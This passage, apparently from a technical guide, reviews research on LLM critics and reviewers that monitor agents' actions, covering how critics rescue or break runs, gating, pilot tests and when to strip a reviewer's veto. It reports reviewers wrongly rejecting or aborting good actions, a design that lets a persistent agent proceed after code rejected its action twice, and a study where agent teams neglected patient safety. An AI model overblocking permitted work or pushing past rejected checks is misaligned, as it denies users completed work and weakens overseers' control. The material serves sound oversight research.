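In one of Qwen's runs, the question asked which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The critic intervened, so the agent began a search, which triggered another intervention. The agent used up its steps without submitting an answer. In all the broken runs that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps if the critic had not intervened.

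Most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all, and the timing of the interruptions mattered little. On HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate fell from 57% to 51% when the critic decided when to intervene, and to 49% when the system intervened just as often but at random.

A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 ought to do much better than random timing. This one may have fallen short because it had learned to recognize difficult tasks rather than bad steps. It was trained with every step of a failed run labeled as a failure, and its AUROC pooled steps from 21 test tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns that task difficulty or the model's ability alone can produce a high AUROC, and recommends also calculating AUROC among runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) likewise compares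 successes and failures of the same model on the same task.

Better prediction would have helped only to a limited extent. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that undoing actions only in runs that were going to fail would raise success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points, depending on the model. Running the agent twice without a critic and always choosing the better result would add 7 to 11 points. That figure is also an ideal, because it assumes a perfect judge of finished runs, but it shows that many failing tasks succeed on a plain second attempt.

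Replacing the standard warning with a more detailed explanation written by the agent's own model had mixed effects. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The success rates are the paper's strongest evidence, because its counts of rescued and broken runs are inconsistent with them. For GLM, the counts for HotPotQA and GAIA add up to 58 rescues and 13 broken runs, which would imply a clear gain, but GLM's success rate never rose on either benchmark. The paper also reports that MiniMax had 7.3 broken runs for every rescue, but its table lists nearly equal counts, 62 and 61.

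The experiment shows that an accurate critic can do harm, but it doesn't show that one usually does. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such studies, gives the same caveat. It suggests keeping the content of the intervention fixed, varying only the rule that triggers it, and counting both the runs that the intervention rescues and the runs that it breaks.

### A pilot test

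Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. The tester runs each task with and without the critic, estimates f, r and d, and deploys the critic only if f exceeds d/(r + d) by a safety margin.

In a test with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. The critic turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. At those rates, a critic helps only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time, so the test predicted a gain. In the full evaluation on 202 tasks, the best variant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

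Within the pilot, comparing the failure rate with the threshold d/(r + d) gives the same result as comparing success with and without the critic, because the failure rate exceeds the threshold exactly when the critic rescues more runs than it breaks. Separate estimates of r and d become useful for predicting whether the critic will help when the failure rate is about to change, for instance because the agent will receive easier tasks. The prediction holds only if r and d stay the same.

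Fifty tasks are enough to detect a collapse like MiniMax's, which would turn about 13 successes into failures, but not to reliably detect a loss of three points. Even with 300 runs per variant on HotPotQA, the researchers could detect only differences of about five points. The estimate of d is especially rough when the agent rarely succeeds. On ALFWorld, for example, 50 tasks yield only five or six successes per pass.

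Some outcomes would change between runs even without a critic. The tester can count these changes by running the same tasks a second time without the critic, then subtract them from the apparent rescues and broken runs. The result applies only to similar work. Vasudev and colleagues consider it unreliable to measure d on questions and then deploy the critic on coding.

### A critic that did worse than random search

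*The Critic Can Hurt* examines a different kind of decision, in which a critic helps find a good machine-learning model for a table of data. The search space has 96 configurations, which combine eight model families, four data transformations and three groups of settings. The researchers trained and scored all 96 in advance so that every search used the same stored results.

A search lasts eight rounds. In each round, an LLM reads the scores so far, comments on them and chooses the next configuration to try. The search returns the configuration with the best score on validation data, and the researchers then look up its score on separate test data. The score is AUC (the same measure as AUROC), used here to measure the performance of the machine-learning model rather than the critic.

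The paper compares four versions of the search, which it calls a four-arm audit:

| Version | How it chooses the next configuration |
|---|---|
| No critic | At random from those not yet tried |
| Second random search | The same, with different random numbers |
| Real critic | The LLM chooses |
| Oracle | Always the untried configuration with the best validation score |

The second random search shows how much two searches differ by chance, and the oracle shows the most that any critic could achieve.

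With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random on seven of eight datasets. The loss in AUC was typically about 0.03, but ranged from 0.007 on a bank-marketing dataset to 0.245 on Adult, a set of census records, where the average AUC was 0.68 instead of 0.93. On the eighth dataset, the search did better than random by 0.006. Even a well-informed search policy gained at most about 0.005 over random choice.

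Because the search keeps its best result, an average of 0.68 on Adult means nearly every run must have spent all eight rounds on poor configurations. In the paper's sample run on Adult, however, the LLM picked an excellent configuration first and then seven worse ones, while repeating that the first type of model had performed well. That run still ended with the excellent result, so it illustrates bad guidance but not the large loss.

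The researchers repeated the test with seven models on six datasets, which they chose partly because Llama 3.1 8B had done badly on them. The table shows the difference in AUC from random search:

| Dataset | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Ministral 14B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | −0.210 | −0.245 | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
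| electricity | −0.064 | −0.072 | −0.012 | +0.012 | +0.008 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| jm1 | −0.008 | −0.080 | −0.003 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| kc1 | 0.000 | −0.028 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| bank-marketing | Not tested | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.001 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| credit-g | Not tested | +0.006 | −0.005 | −0.012 | −0.007 | +0.006 | −0.001 |

The very large losses occurred only with two small models, but size does not fully explain the losses. The 70B model did worse than random on five datasets, while a newer 8B model stayed close to zero on most of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, never lost more than 0.001.

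The harm also shrank in a larger and longer search. With 250 configurations and 20 rounds, the Llama 3.1 8B critic's result on Adult went from −0.245 to +0.0003, and on jm1 from −0.080 to −0.004. Both the number of configurations and the number of rounds changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In a separate simulation with a critic designed to mislead, enlarging the search space made the harm worse on all five datasets tested. This suggests that the extra rounds are more likely to have reduced the harm.

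In other searches, the same 8B critic had no clear effect on credit scoring or text classification, and it slightly improved forecasting and document retrieval.

### Random errors and consistent misdirection

To find out which errors do the damage, the researchers took a good search policy and replaced some or all of its choices. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUC by at most 0.005, while using the worst available configuration every time lowered it by 0.019 to 0.093. On most datasets, the loss exceeded 0.01 only once these worst choices filled 60% to 90% of the rounds.

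The search keeps the best configuration found so far, so no choice by the critic can lower the result. A random choice is as likely to improve it as a round without a critic, but a choice that consistently avoids the good configurations wastes the round. If the search needs one to three useful rounds out of eight, it can waste the other five to seven.

Formatting errors in the real runs had a similar effect. When the LLM did not name a valid configuration, the code picked one at random. This happened in 18 of 64 rounds on credit-g, where the critic did no harm. On Adult, where the critic did the most harm, every answer was valid.

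### When a critic can beat random search

The paper turns this explanation into a simple model. In each round, one of three things happens:

- With probability q, the critic is competent and picks the best of m random configurations.
- With probability β, it is misleading and picks something that can't improve the result.
- Otherwise, its pick is random.

Only the best result counts, so a competent round is worth m random draws, a misleading round none and a random round one. The average number of draws per round is

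qm + (1 − q − β) = 1 + q(m − 1) − β

Random search gets one draw per round. The critic therefore provides more draws than random search only if

q(m − 1) > β

The condition is necessary for a benefit. To see why, let F be the probability that a random draw fails to improve on the current best. A misleading round always fails, a random round fails with probability F, and a competent round fails only if all m of its draws fail, which has probability Fᵐ. The critic's chance of improvement in a round, minus that of random search, works out as

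(1 − F) × [q(F + F² + … + Fᵐ⁻¹) − β]

The sum in the round brackets has m − 1 terms, each smaller than 1 as long as an improvement is possible. If q(m − 1) is no greater than β, the difference can't be positive, so the critic can't beat random search.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. Suppose half of all configurations are good and half are bad, with q = 0.3, m = 3 and β = 0.3. Then q(m − 1) is 0.6, twice as large as β. A competent round finds a good configuration unless all three draws are bad, so its chance is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The critic's overall chance per round is

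0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4625

Random search is better, with a chance of 0.5. The extra draws in a competent round are partly wasted, because finding two good configurations in the same round is no better than finding one. This seldom happens when good configurations are rare, so the condition is then approximately correct.

In this example, the harm fades in longer searches because both methods almost always succeed. After eight rounds, search with the critic has found a good configuration 99.3% of the time, and random search 99.6%. The model assumes that rounds are independent, and the researchers did not measure q, m or β for any real critic, so we can't use the condition to show that a real critic is safe.

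### Gates that ignore the critic

The paper tests two gates that decide whether the next round should follow the critic or choose at random. The simpler gate switches to a random choice when the critic's latest pick did not improve the result. The other is a small trained detector that uses the latest score, its difference from the best score, and the share of rounds used. It identified wasteful steps with an AUC of 0.98.

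Over six datasets, these were the average differences from random search:

| Policy | Difference in AUC |
|---|---|
| Critic without a gate | −0.0054 |
| Critic with simple gate | +0.0005 |
| Critic with trained detector | −0.0002 |

The gates removed the average loss but added almost nothing beyond random search, which needs no LLM calls. Neither gate guaranteed a safe result on every dataset, and the accurate detector did no better than the simple rule. The loss without a gate was 0.0054, much smaller than the typical loss of 0.03 in the main audit, so the harm evidently varied in size between experiments.

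### From search guidance to rejection

The critic in these experiments chooses the next trial and has no veto. A single LLM call produces both the criticism and the choice, so the paper measures them together. Applying the paper's results to a critic that approves or rejects actions is an inference.

Two reviewers for the shop's data pipeline could both have a false-rejection rate of 5% but make different mistakes. Among every 100 good proposals, five add checks on incoming data, such as the delivery-date check. The first reviewer rejects a random 5% of good proposals. The second mistakes data checks for surplus steps, so it rejects all five and approves the other 95.

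If the first reviewer blocks the date check, the agent can propose it again. The chance of three rejections in a row is about one in 8,000 if the verdicts are independent, and each extra review costs about a cent. The second reviewer rejects the check every time, however good the justification. In the earlier example, blank dates cost the shop an average of $5 a night, so the second reviewer's error costs about $1,800 a year. A test should report false rejections separately for each kind of action, because both reviewers would have the same overall rate.

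The comparison with search doesn't hold when an action can't be undone. Search tolerates random errors because it keeps its best result and can try again. A live system has no such protection if a reviewer mistakenly approves deleting valuable data, so even rare, random errors can be disastrous.

The reason given for a rejection can also steer the agent. *RIPPLE* (2026) tested this by stopping a coding agent's runs at fixed points and changing only the critique the agent received. Compared with no critique, a specific one raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, and a generic one of the same length raised it by 2.2. A critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered the rate by 14.2 points and caused more of the previously passing tests to fail.

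### Critics of plans and finished analyses

Other experiments found benefits. Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HEUREKABENCH*, asked an agent 50 open-ended research questions about data from single cells. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 against published findings. The researchers placed an LLM critic either after the initial plan or at the end of the analysis, where it could suggest further work. These are the average scores over three runs:

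| Agent's model | No critic | Critic reviews the plan | Critic reviews the finished analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

Criticism at the end raised GPT-OSS's score by 15%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a single run, in which 16 answers improved noticeably and nine got worse. With the critic, GPT-OSS scored close to the 2.58 that Claude Sonnet 4 achieved without one. Criticism at the end slightly lowered Qwen's score, and criticism of the plan lowered both models' scores.

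When the critic ran at the end, weak answers gained the most. GPT-OSS's 30 lowest-scoring answers rose from 1.32 to 1.91 on average. This fits the formula, since poor work gives the critic more to fix and less to break. But some of the rise would have happened anyway, because answers chosen for their low scores tend to do better on a second attempt. The gain also includes the value of extra work, because the agent did more analysis after the critic's advice, which it was free to ignore.

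Google reports a better result for reviewing plans. Its coding agent, Jules, originally had a critic that examined finished code in a single pass (Google, *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*). In January 2026, Google added a critic that reviews and refines every plan that doesn't need a person's approval, before Jules runs any code. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) reports that this reduced task failure rates by 9.5% and made planning slightly slower.

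This is evidence from a deployed product, but the announcement gives no original failure rate, number of tasks or method of comparison. It's also unclear whether 9.5% is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. If 20% of tasks had failed before, the new rate would be 18.1% under the first reading and 10.5% under the second. The critic also refines plans, so some of the benefit may come from its own planning.

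### Critics of individual tool calls

Experiments in which a reviewer checks tool calls before they run are the closest to an approval gate. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had GPT-4o review the calls of a customer-service agent that also used GPT-4o. The agent revised a call after each objection, for up to five rounds.

| Area | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
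| Airline | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| Retail | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Telecom | 41.2% | 64.0% |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.8% |

The whole gain came from telecom, and the average run took 2.4 times as long. In a separate test on single tool calls, the reviewer often objected that a call was incomplete because it contained no results, although the call had not yet run. Telling the reviewer not to expect results cut the share of cases with needless review rounds from 23% to 8%.

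Ta and colleagues also say that o3-mini, their best reviewer on single calls, corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and changed 11.7% of its correct answers to incorrect ones. Something is wrong with these rates. The agent was right about 90% of the time, so the formula gives a loss of about seven points, but the paper reports a small gain.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a randomized trial in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Whenever a retail agent proposed a tool call, the system either ran it directly or sent it to a reviewer, with equal probability. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. This design let them estimate the effect of reviewing each kind of call without replaying a run from the same point.

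With an agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls that read data and reviewing calls that changed it both raised the estimated success rate. In a later test, nine policies each reviewed only one kind of call over 456 conversations, and all nine had a positive estimated effect compared with no review. With the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, the average effect of reviewing read calls was close to zero, although reviewing requests for account details still helped.

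In a second benchmark, where the agents operate a simulated phone, the effects varied by tool. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls that convert a date into a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points. The researchers examined 49 groups of calls without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they treat such results as candidates for further testing.

These gains probably depend heavily on the reviewer's ability to supply a better call. In the retail trial, GPT-6 Luna used high reasoning effort to check GPT-5 nano, which ran with minimal reasoning. If the critic could only reject calls, GPT-5 nano would have to find the correct one itself. The trial measured whether reviews helped complete customers' requests, not whether they removed redundant or needlessly complicated actions.

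## Limiting the harm from an unreliable reviewer

If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good actions and its errors are independent, 64% of runs will have at least one false rejection when it checks 20 good actions per run, compared with 14% when it checks three. Calling the reviewer less often therefore reduces false rejections and saves money, but every bad action that passes the rules without a review goes ahead.

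### Calling the reviewer when the agent is unsure

Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, describe SAG, an agent that consults an LLM critic only when no action clearly stands out. SAG needs a list, A, of every action possible at that moment. The agent's model gives each action a probability q, and code calculates two numbers:

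H = −Σ q(a) ln q(a) / ln |A|

m = ln q(a₁) − ln q(a₂)

H is the normalized entropy, which is 0 if one action has all the probability and 1 if all actions are equally likely. The margin m compares the two most likely actions, a₁ and a₂, and is 0 if they tie. SAG adds 1 to H if m is below 0.2 and calls the critic if the total exceeds 0.4, so it calls the critic if H is above 0.4 or if the top action is less than 1.22 times as likely as the next.

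Each number catches cases that the other misses. If two of 50 possible actions each have a probability of nearly 50%, H is only about 0.18, but m is 0. If one of seven actions has a probability of 40% and the other six have 10% each, m is 1.39, well above the limit, but H is 0.90.

The critic suggests an action, which replaces the agent's own choice. On 134 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and critic, the results were:

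| Version | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 33.0% | 50,000 |
| Critic at every step | 62.0% | 282,000 |
| Critic when the gate calls it | 78.3% | 56,000 |

SAG also fine-tunes the agent after every ten successful tasks, using the actions from its successes, including those the critic suggested. Fine-tuning without a critic reached only 30.2%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the gain. However, a different critic that ran at every step reached 74.2% with the same fine-tuning. A separate comparison in the paper gives 74.8%, not 62.0%, for SAG's own critic running at every step with the same model. Against 74.8%, the gate's advantage is about five tasks. The token savings are much better established than the gain in success.

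The main ablation does not test calling the critic equally often at random moments. It therefore shows that fewer critiques can be better than constant critiques, but not that using H and m to time the critiques places them at the right moments.

SAG's gate would also be poor at catching redundant actions. An agent that has overlooked `clean_ids` may propose `unique_orders` with full confidence, and the gate would then not send the proposal to the critic. Many agents also write free-form commands, for which no list of possible actions exists. Other gates use different signals. In AgentTrust's pilot, the model reviewed only actions that the rules had flagged, and the gates in *The Critic Can Hurt* were based on whether the search was still improving.

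### Learning when a correction helps

*From Uncertainty to Action* measured where corrections help, using 1,864 finished runs from three benchmarks. The researchers returned to every step except the last, inserted a correction and let the agent continue to the end. They tried four kinds of correction: self-reflection, feedback from an LLM critic, an action from a stronger model, and advice based on a note of common failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

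The agent's uncertainty predicted somewhat whether a run would fail (AUROC up to 0.73), but it was a poor predictor of which steps would benefit from advice. Within failed runs, the best of 14 uncertainty measures had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit of the advice. This casts some doubt on SAG's gate, although none of the 14 measures was the one SAG uses, which is calculated over a list of possible actions.

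The researchers then trained a monitor, VoS, to estimate from all 14 measures how much a correction at each step would change the final score. VoS intervenes only if the estimate exceeds a threshold set by a harm budget. The researchers took the highest estimate from each successful training run and chose a threshold that only a small share of these estimates exceeded. They allowed shares between 5% and 30%.

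VoS improved on the unmodified agent in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and mode of use, by 7.8 points on average, but the gains varied widely. When VoS intervened during the run, success with Qwen3.6-35B rose from 52.5% to 71.1% on ALFWorld, but only from 65.5% to 66.6% on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. Correcting every AppWorld run lowered Qwen's success by 9.9 points. For the other agent, Gemma, a monitor trained to predict failure instead of benefit raised success only from 69.0% to 69.3% when it reviewed finished AppWorld runs, compared with 73.4% for VoS.

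VoS used the advice based on common failures because monitors built on the critic or on either of the other corrections did worse. The results are therefore evidence about when to intervene, not about the value of LLM critics. The method takes a lot of compute because it requires rerunning the agent from every step for each new benchmark, agent and type of correction. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

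A team can adopt the harm budget without the rest of the method. Suppose the shop has 200 proposals that it knows are good, and its reviewer scores each one by how strongly it favours rejection. With a budget of 2%, the shop sets the threshold so that the reviewer rejects at most four of them. The shop then has to count how many bad proposals still score above the threshold.

### Asking narrow questions and acting on confident answers

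An LLM reviewer has fewer chances to make mistakes if it answers specific questions instead of giving an overall verdict. ActGov limits its LLM to filling in a few fields of a fixed record. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a critic that reduces a policy to yes-or-no questions and acts only on confident answers.

The preparation happens before deployment. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the policy and writes three things for each tool that changes a record:

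- questions about the conversation, such as whether the user requested a cancellation or only asked about it
- a logical rule that combines the answers
- a Python function that checks dates, amounts and counts in the records

For technical support, the model also writes a checklist of steps that the agent must try before giving up. The model then gets one chance to repair its code after seeing calls that the code flagged. On held-out airline tasks, this repair cut false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls. Finally, a filter removes any question that signals a violation in more than 10% of logged calls to its tool, because real violations should be rare. The filter removed 17 of the 86 airline questions.

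When the agent is running, JevAct works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action. JevAct checks it only if it would change a record or end the attempt to help the user.
2. For a change to a record, code looks for violations in the data.
3. A separate model, Kev-27B, gives a probability for each answer without writing any text. For these changes, an answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.
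4. If the code finds a violation or the answers break the rule, JevAct discards the proposal and tells the agent which checks failed.
5. The agent can revise a change twice, or a decision to give up once. After that, its next proposal goes ahead without a check.

Step 5 prevents a deadlock, but it also lets a persistent agent do something that the code has rejected twice. In a two-stage critic, only the LLM stage should allow an action after repeatedly rejecting it.

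The researchers tested JevAct on 50 airline tasks, 114 telecom support tasks and 800 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. BFCL has no written policy, so JevAct used two general checks there. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in all three attempts, without and with JevAct:

| Agent's model | Airline | Telecom | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0 → 46.0 | 11.4 → 17.5 | 38.2 → 47.8 |
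| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 → 76.0 | 39.5 → 80.7 | 55.9 → 59.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.0 → 44.0 | 28.1 → 34.2 | 33.6 → 33.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.0 → 50.0 | 28.9 → 51.8 | 39.9 → 47.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0 → 76.0 | 57.9 → 81.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0 → 66.0 | 53.5 → 68.4 | 41.4 → 45.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 19.3 → 31.6 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 74.6 → 82.5 | Not tested |
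| Llama 3.3 70B | Not tested | Not tested | 10.5 → 11.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Not tested | Not tested | 15.5 → 17.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not tested | Not tested | 61.5 → 61.6 |

The gains are largest in telecom, probably because agents there often gave up too early, a problem the checklist targets. They may not carry over to real customers, because the gain disappeared (a change of −1.8 points) when a different model, gpt-oss-120b, played the customer. On BFCL, five of the nine agents solved slightly fewer tasks in at least one of three attempts, so JevAct mostly made them more consistent at tasks they could already do.

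The strict threshold keeps false rejections rare but misses many bad calls. On 260 airline calls with known answers, Kev-27B wrongly flagged two of 159 good calls and caught 32 of 101 bad ones. No threshold could have caught all the rest, because 42 of the bad calls violated nothing the questions asked about. The questions covered the airline's policy but not everything the customer had asked for.

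A 68% miss rate would be far too high for steps that delete data, but it may be acceptable for steps that waste a few cents. One BFCL check comes close to judging redundancy. It flags a change if it is almost certain that the user didn't request it and no error message requires it. The paper doesn't report this check's results separately. For the shop's pipeline, a narrow question might be whether `clean_ids` already removes every order that `unique_orders` would remove.

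### Requiring evidence for an objection

A critic can also ignore any objection that comes without evidence. One pattern that Handschuh and colleagues catalogue applies this to changes to a set of rules, such as a university's admission criteria. An LLM reads the reason for the change and a list of the decisions it would alter. For each decision that seems to contradict the reason, it returns the case, a quotation from the reason and a remark. Code accepts the remark only if the quotation appears word for word in the reason and the change alters the decision in that case. An accepted remark doesn't reject the change, but a person has to deal with it before the change can take effect.

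In a pilot, the researchers had gpt-oss-20b review 20 changes three times each. Half of the changes contained one planted contradiction. The model found the contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews, and made no remark in 29 of 30 reviews of the sound changes. The quotation check did not affect these results, because all 34 remarks quoted the text correctly. At least one of those remarks must have been a false alarm about a sound change, so an accurate quotation doesn't guarantee that the objection is right.

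The check can also discard correct answers. In another of the group's tests, in which an 8B model extracted facts from documents, a strict quotation rule rejected correct values because the model quoted badly. Accuracy was 45% with the rule and 60% for the model alone.

The shop's pipeline could require a reviewer that calls `unique_orders` redundant to quote the line in `clean_ids` that removes repeated orders. If a code check can't find the quoted line in that function, the objection is ignored and the step goes ahead. The reviewer could still misunderstand a line that it quotes correctly.

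Quotations work less well when the reviewer objects to unjustified complexity, because the objection is often that evidence is missing. Before the reviewer weighs any test result the proposer cites, code can check that the result exists.

A check only helps if the verdict depends on it. Handschuh and colleagues use the term "decorative check" for one that a system records but never acts on. Checking whether the quoted line exists is decorative in this sense if the shop logs the result but rejects the step either way.

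### A reviewer with a defined role

*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a customer-service agent into three roles. A Navigator keeps a structured record of what the customer wants, which constraints apply and what remains to be done. An Operator talks to the customer and proposes actions. A Director reviews only the actions that would change something, such as an order, and answers PASS, REVISE or ABORT.

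They compared this design with AutoGen, a general framework in which one model solves the task, another verifies the solution and a third produces the final action. The table averages the results for four small Qwen3 models in simulated shop and airline tasks. "Correct changes" is the share of executed changes that were right.

| Version | Shop: tasks completed | Shop: correct changes | Airline: tasks completed | Airline: correct changes |
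|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 41.2% | 77.4% | 35.2% | 82.0% |
| AutoGen | 40.1% | 78.3% | 38.0% | 85.9% |
| Navigator and Operator, no Director | 50.0% | About as for agent alone | 39.3% | About as for agent alone |
| Director using the same small model | 48.8% | 78.8% | 39.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.1 as Director, without ABORT | 55.2% | 79.8% | 46.5% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.1 as Director, with ABORT | 53.4% | 87.4% | 43.7% | 91.5% |

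The complete design clearly beat AutoGen, but much of the gain in the shop came from the Navigator's record rather than from review. Adding a Director that used the agent's own small model hardly changed task completion, but a Director using GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, raised it further. When GPT-5.1 only rebuilt the record at the points where a Director would have asked for a revision, the gains were small, so the request to revise evidently mattered too.

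Letting the Director abort made the executed changes more accurate but reduced the number of completed tasks. About a third of the aborts in the shop, and a quarter in the airline, occurred in tasks that the agent alone completed at least half the time. Some of these aborts were probably false rejections. In the shop, each increase in the strictness of the Director's instructions also made the changes more accurate and lowered the completion rate.

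In larger teams of agents, it also matters who is responsible for the whole result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight coding agents, all running the same Claude model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. With Opus 4.7, it was 36 points lower.

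Mutual review didn't reliably close this gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and reviews by the manager. Each part of the program counted as finished only after its reviewer approved it.

It worked better to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the complete program and able to change any file. Across all five Claude models, this raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. A safety specification written by the manager raised it by 15 points, and both together raised it by 32. The lead alone was less reliable with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and the combination was the most consistent. A possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that agents in ordinary teams tested the complete program less often and were less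 likely to fix problems they noticed outside their own part.

Catching more cases also meant treating more patients and exceeding the cost target by more. The study measured finished programs, not verdicts on single actions, but it still suggests a precaution against complexity. Because each new step in a pipeline can look reasonable by itself, one reviewer should be responsible for the size and cost of the whole pipeline, with a written standard and the authority to remove steps.

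### Testing the two stages separately

Even with these safeguards, a team can't tell whether its LLM stage is worth having until it compares four versions of its workflow: no critic, rules only, LLM only, and both.

*Think Before You Act* includes such a comparison for the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt per task:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No critic | 50.0% |
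| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Kev-27B's questions only | 57.1% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |

The code checks produced most of the improvement. With Kev-27B's questions added, the agent completed about two more tasks out of 50, which could be chance. The last row is a placebo that tests whether a second attempt alone would help. A second attempt alone didn't help GPT-4.1, but in a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, sending back every change worked as well as the complete critic.

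The model can add much more in other settings. Handschuh and colleagues report figures from a hackathon project in which an agent handled 500 invented invoices, 300 of which it should not have paid. An 8B model alone paid 178 of these, code checks alone paid 89, and a combination in which either could block paid none. On a separate set of 600, run before the developers had added some of the checks, the numbers were 337, 174 and 29. Both comparisons concern forbidden or incorrect actions, so a team that wants to know about redundancy has to run its own test:

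1. **Fix the tasks and labels first.** Choose typical tasks and decide what counts as success before the first run. Someone other than the author of the reviewer's prompt should label the proposals, and the reviewer's own model should not.
2. **Run all four versions on the same tasks.** Use fixed model versions, the same limits on steps and several attempts per task. Work on a copy of the data, because without the rules the agent may delete a production table. If the budget allows, add the placebo and repeat the no-critic baseline to see how much results vary by chance.
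3. **Seed known proposals.** Give each stage the same set of good and bad proposals, including the ones that the other stage would have stopped. The good ones should include retries, independent checks and safeguards such as the delivery-date check. The bad ones should include duplicate components and additions with too little benefit. Where possible, use pairs that differ only in the fact that makes one of them bad.
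4. **Count the results.** Record false rejections and misses for each kind of action, escalations, missing verdicts, finished tasks, time, and total cost including revisions. For lasting changes, also record what the finished workflow costs to run, because a redundant step seldom makes a task fail.
5. **Repeat the test when a model changes.** This applies to the proposer's model as well as the reviewer's, since a better proposer leaves fewer failures to rescue and makes different mistakes. After a change to a prompt or rule, the seeded proposals alone provide a cheap first check.

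Small samples can only reveal large problems. If a reviewer rejects 5 of 100 good proposals, its actual false-rejection rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If it rejects none of 50, the rate could still be about 6%.

### When to take away the veto

Suppose the shop tests its critic on 200 tasks and seeds 100 good and 100 bad proposals. Half of the bad ones break a hard constraint, and the other half are redundant or needlessly complicated. These results are invented:

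| Version | Tasks finished | False rejections | Misses | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 150 | 0 | 100 | $0.20 |
| Rules only | 164 | 2 | 52 | $0.20 |
| LLM only | 152 | 9 | 27 | $0.27 |
| Both | 158 | 11 | 13 | $0.26 |

The complete critic has far fewer misses than the rules alone, but the agent finishes six fewer tasks with it. Suppose the LLM stage led the agent to finish four tasks it would otherwise have failed, and to fail ten it would otherwise have finished. If the stage had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so this result wouldn't prove that the LLM stage does harm.

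The shop doesn't need such proof, because the LLM stage is an added component with a cost and should meet the same standard as the ensemble in action 4. Unless the leaner workflow saves more than the reviews and lost tasks cost, nobody has shown that the benefit is sufficient.

| Test result | What to do with the LLM stage |
|---|---|
| Both stages together finish more tasks than the rules alone, or leave a cheaper workflow at no loss | Keep the veto |
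| The reviewer can tell good proposals from bad, but its rejections cost more than they save | Make it advisory |
| It rejects good proposals about as often as bad ones | Remove it |
| Sending every proposal back once works just as well | Remove it and keep the second attempt if that helps |
| Nearly all its useful catches follow a pattern that code can test | Write the rule and remove the reviewer |

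In the invented results, the reviewer distinguishes good proposals from bad, so the shop should make it advisory. The proposer would receive an objection once and could then go ahead anyway. The shop has to test this version too, because in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues even warnings that blocked nothing often lowered success. If the advisory version also does harm, the reviewer can log its verdicts without showing them to the agent.

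The reviewer can have a veto over some kinds of action and not others. It might keep its veto over new components, which cost money every night, and only comment on single queries. If it keeps rejecting data checks, the shop can remove its veto over those alone. Hard constraints stay in force whatever happens to the LLM stage.

A reviewer without a veto still produces verdicts, so the shop can have a person label a sample of its approvals and rejections each month. If a new model makes fewer false rejections in that sample, the shop can run the four versions again. It can then restore the veto if the complete critic does better than the rules alone.
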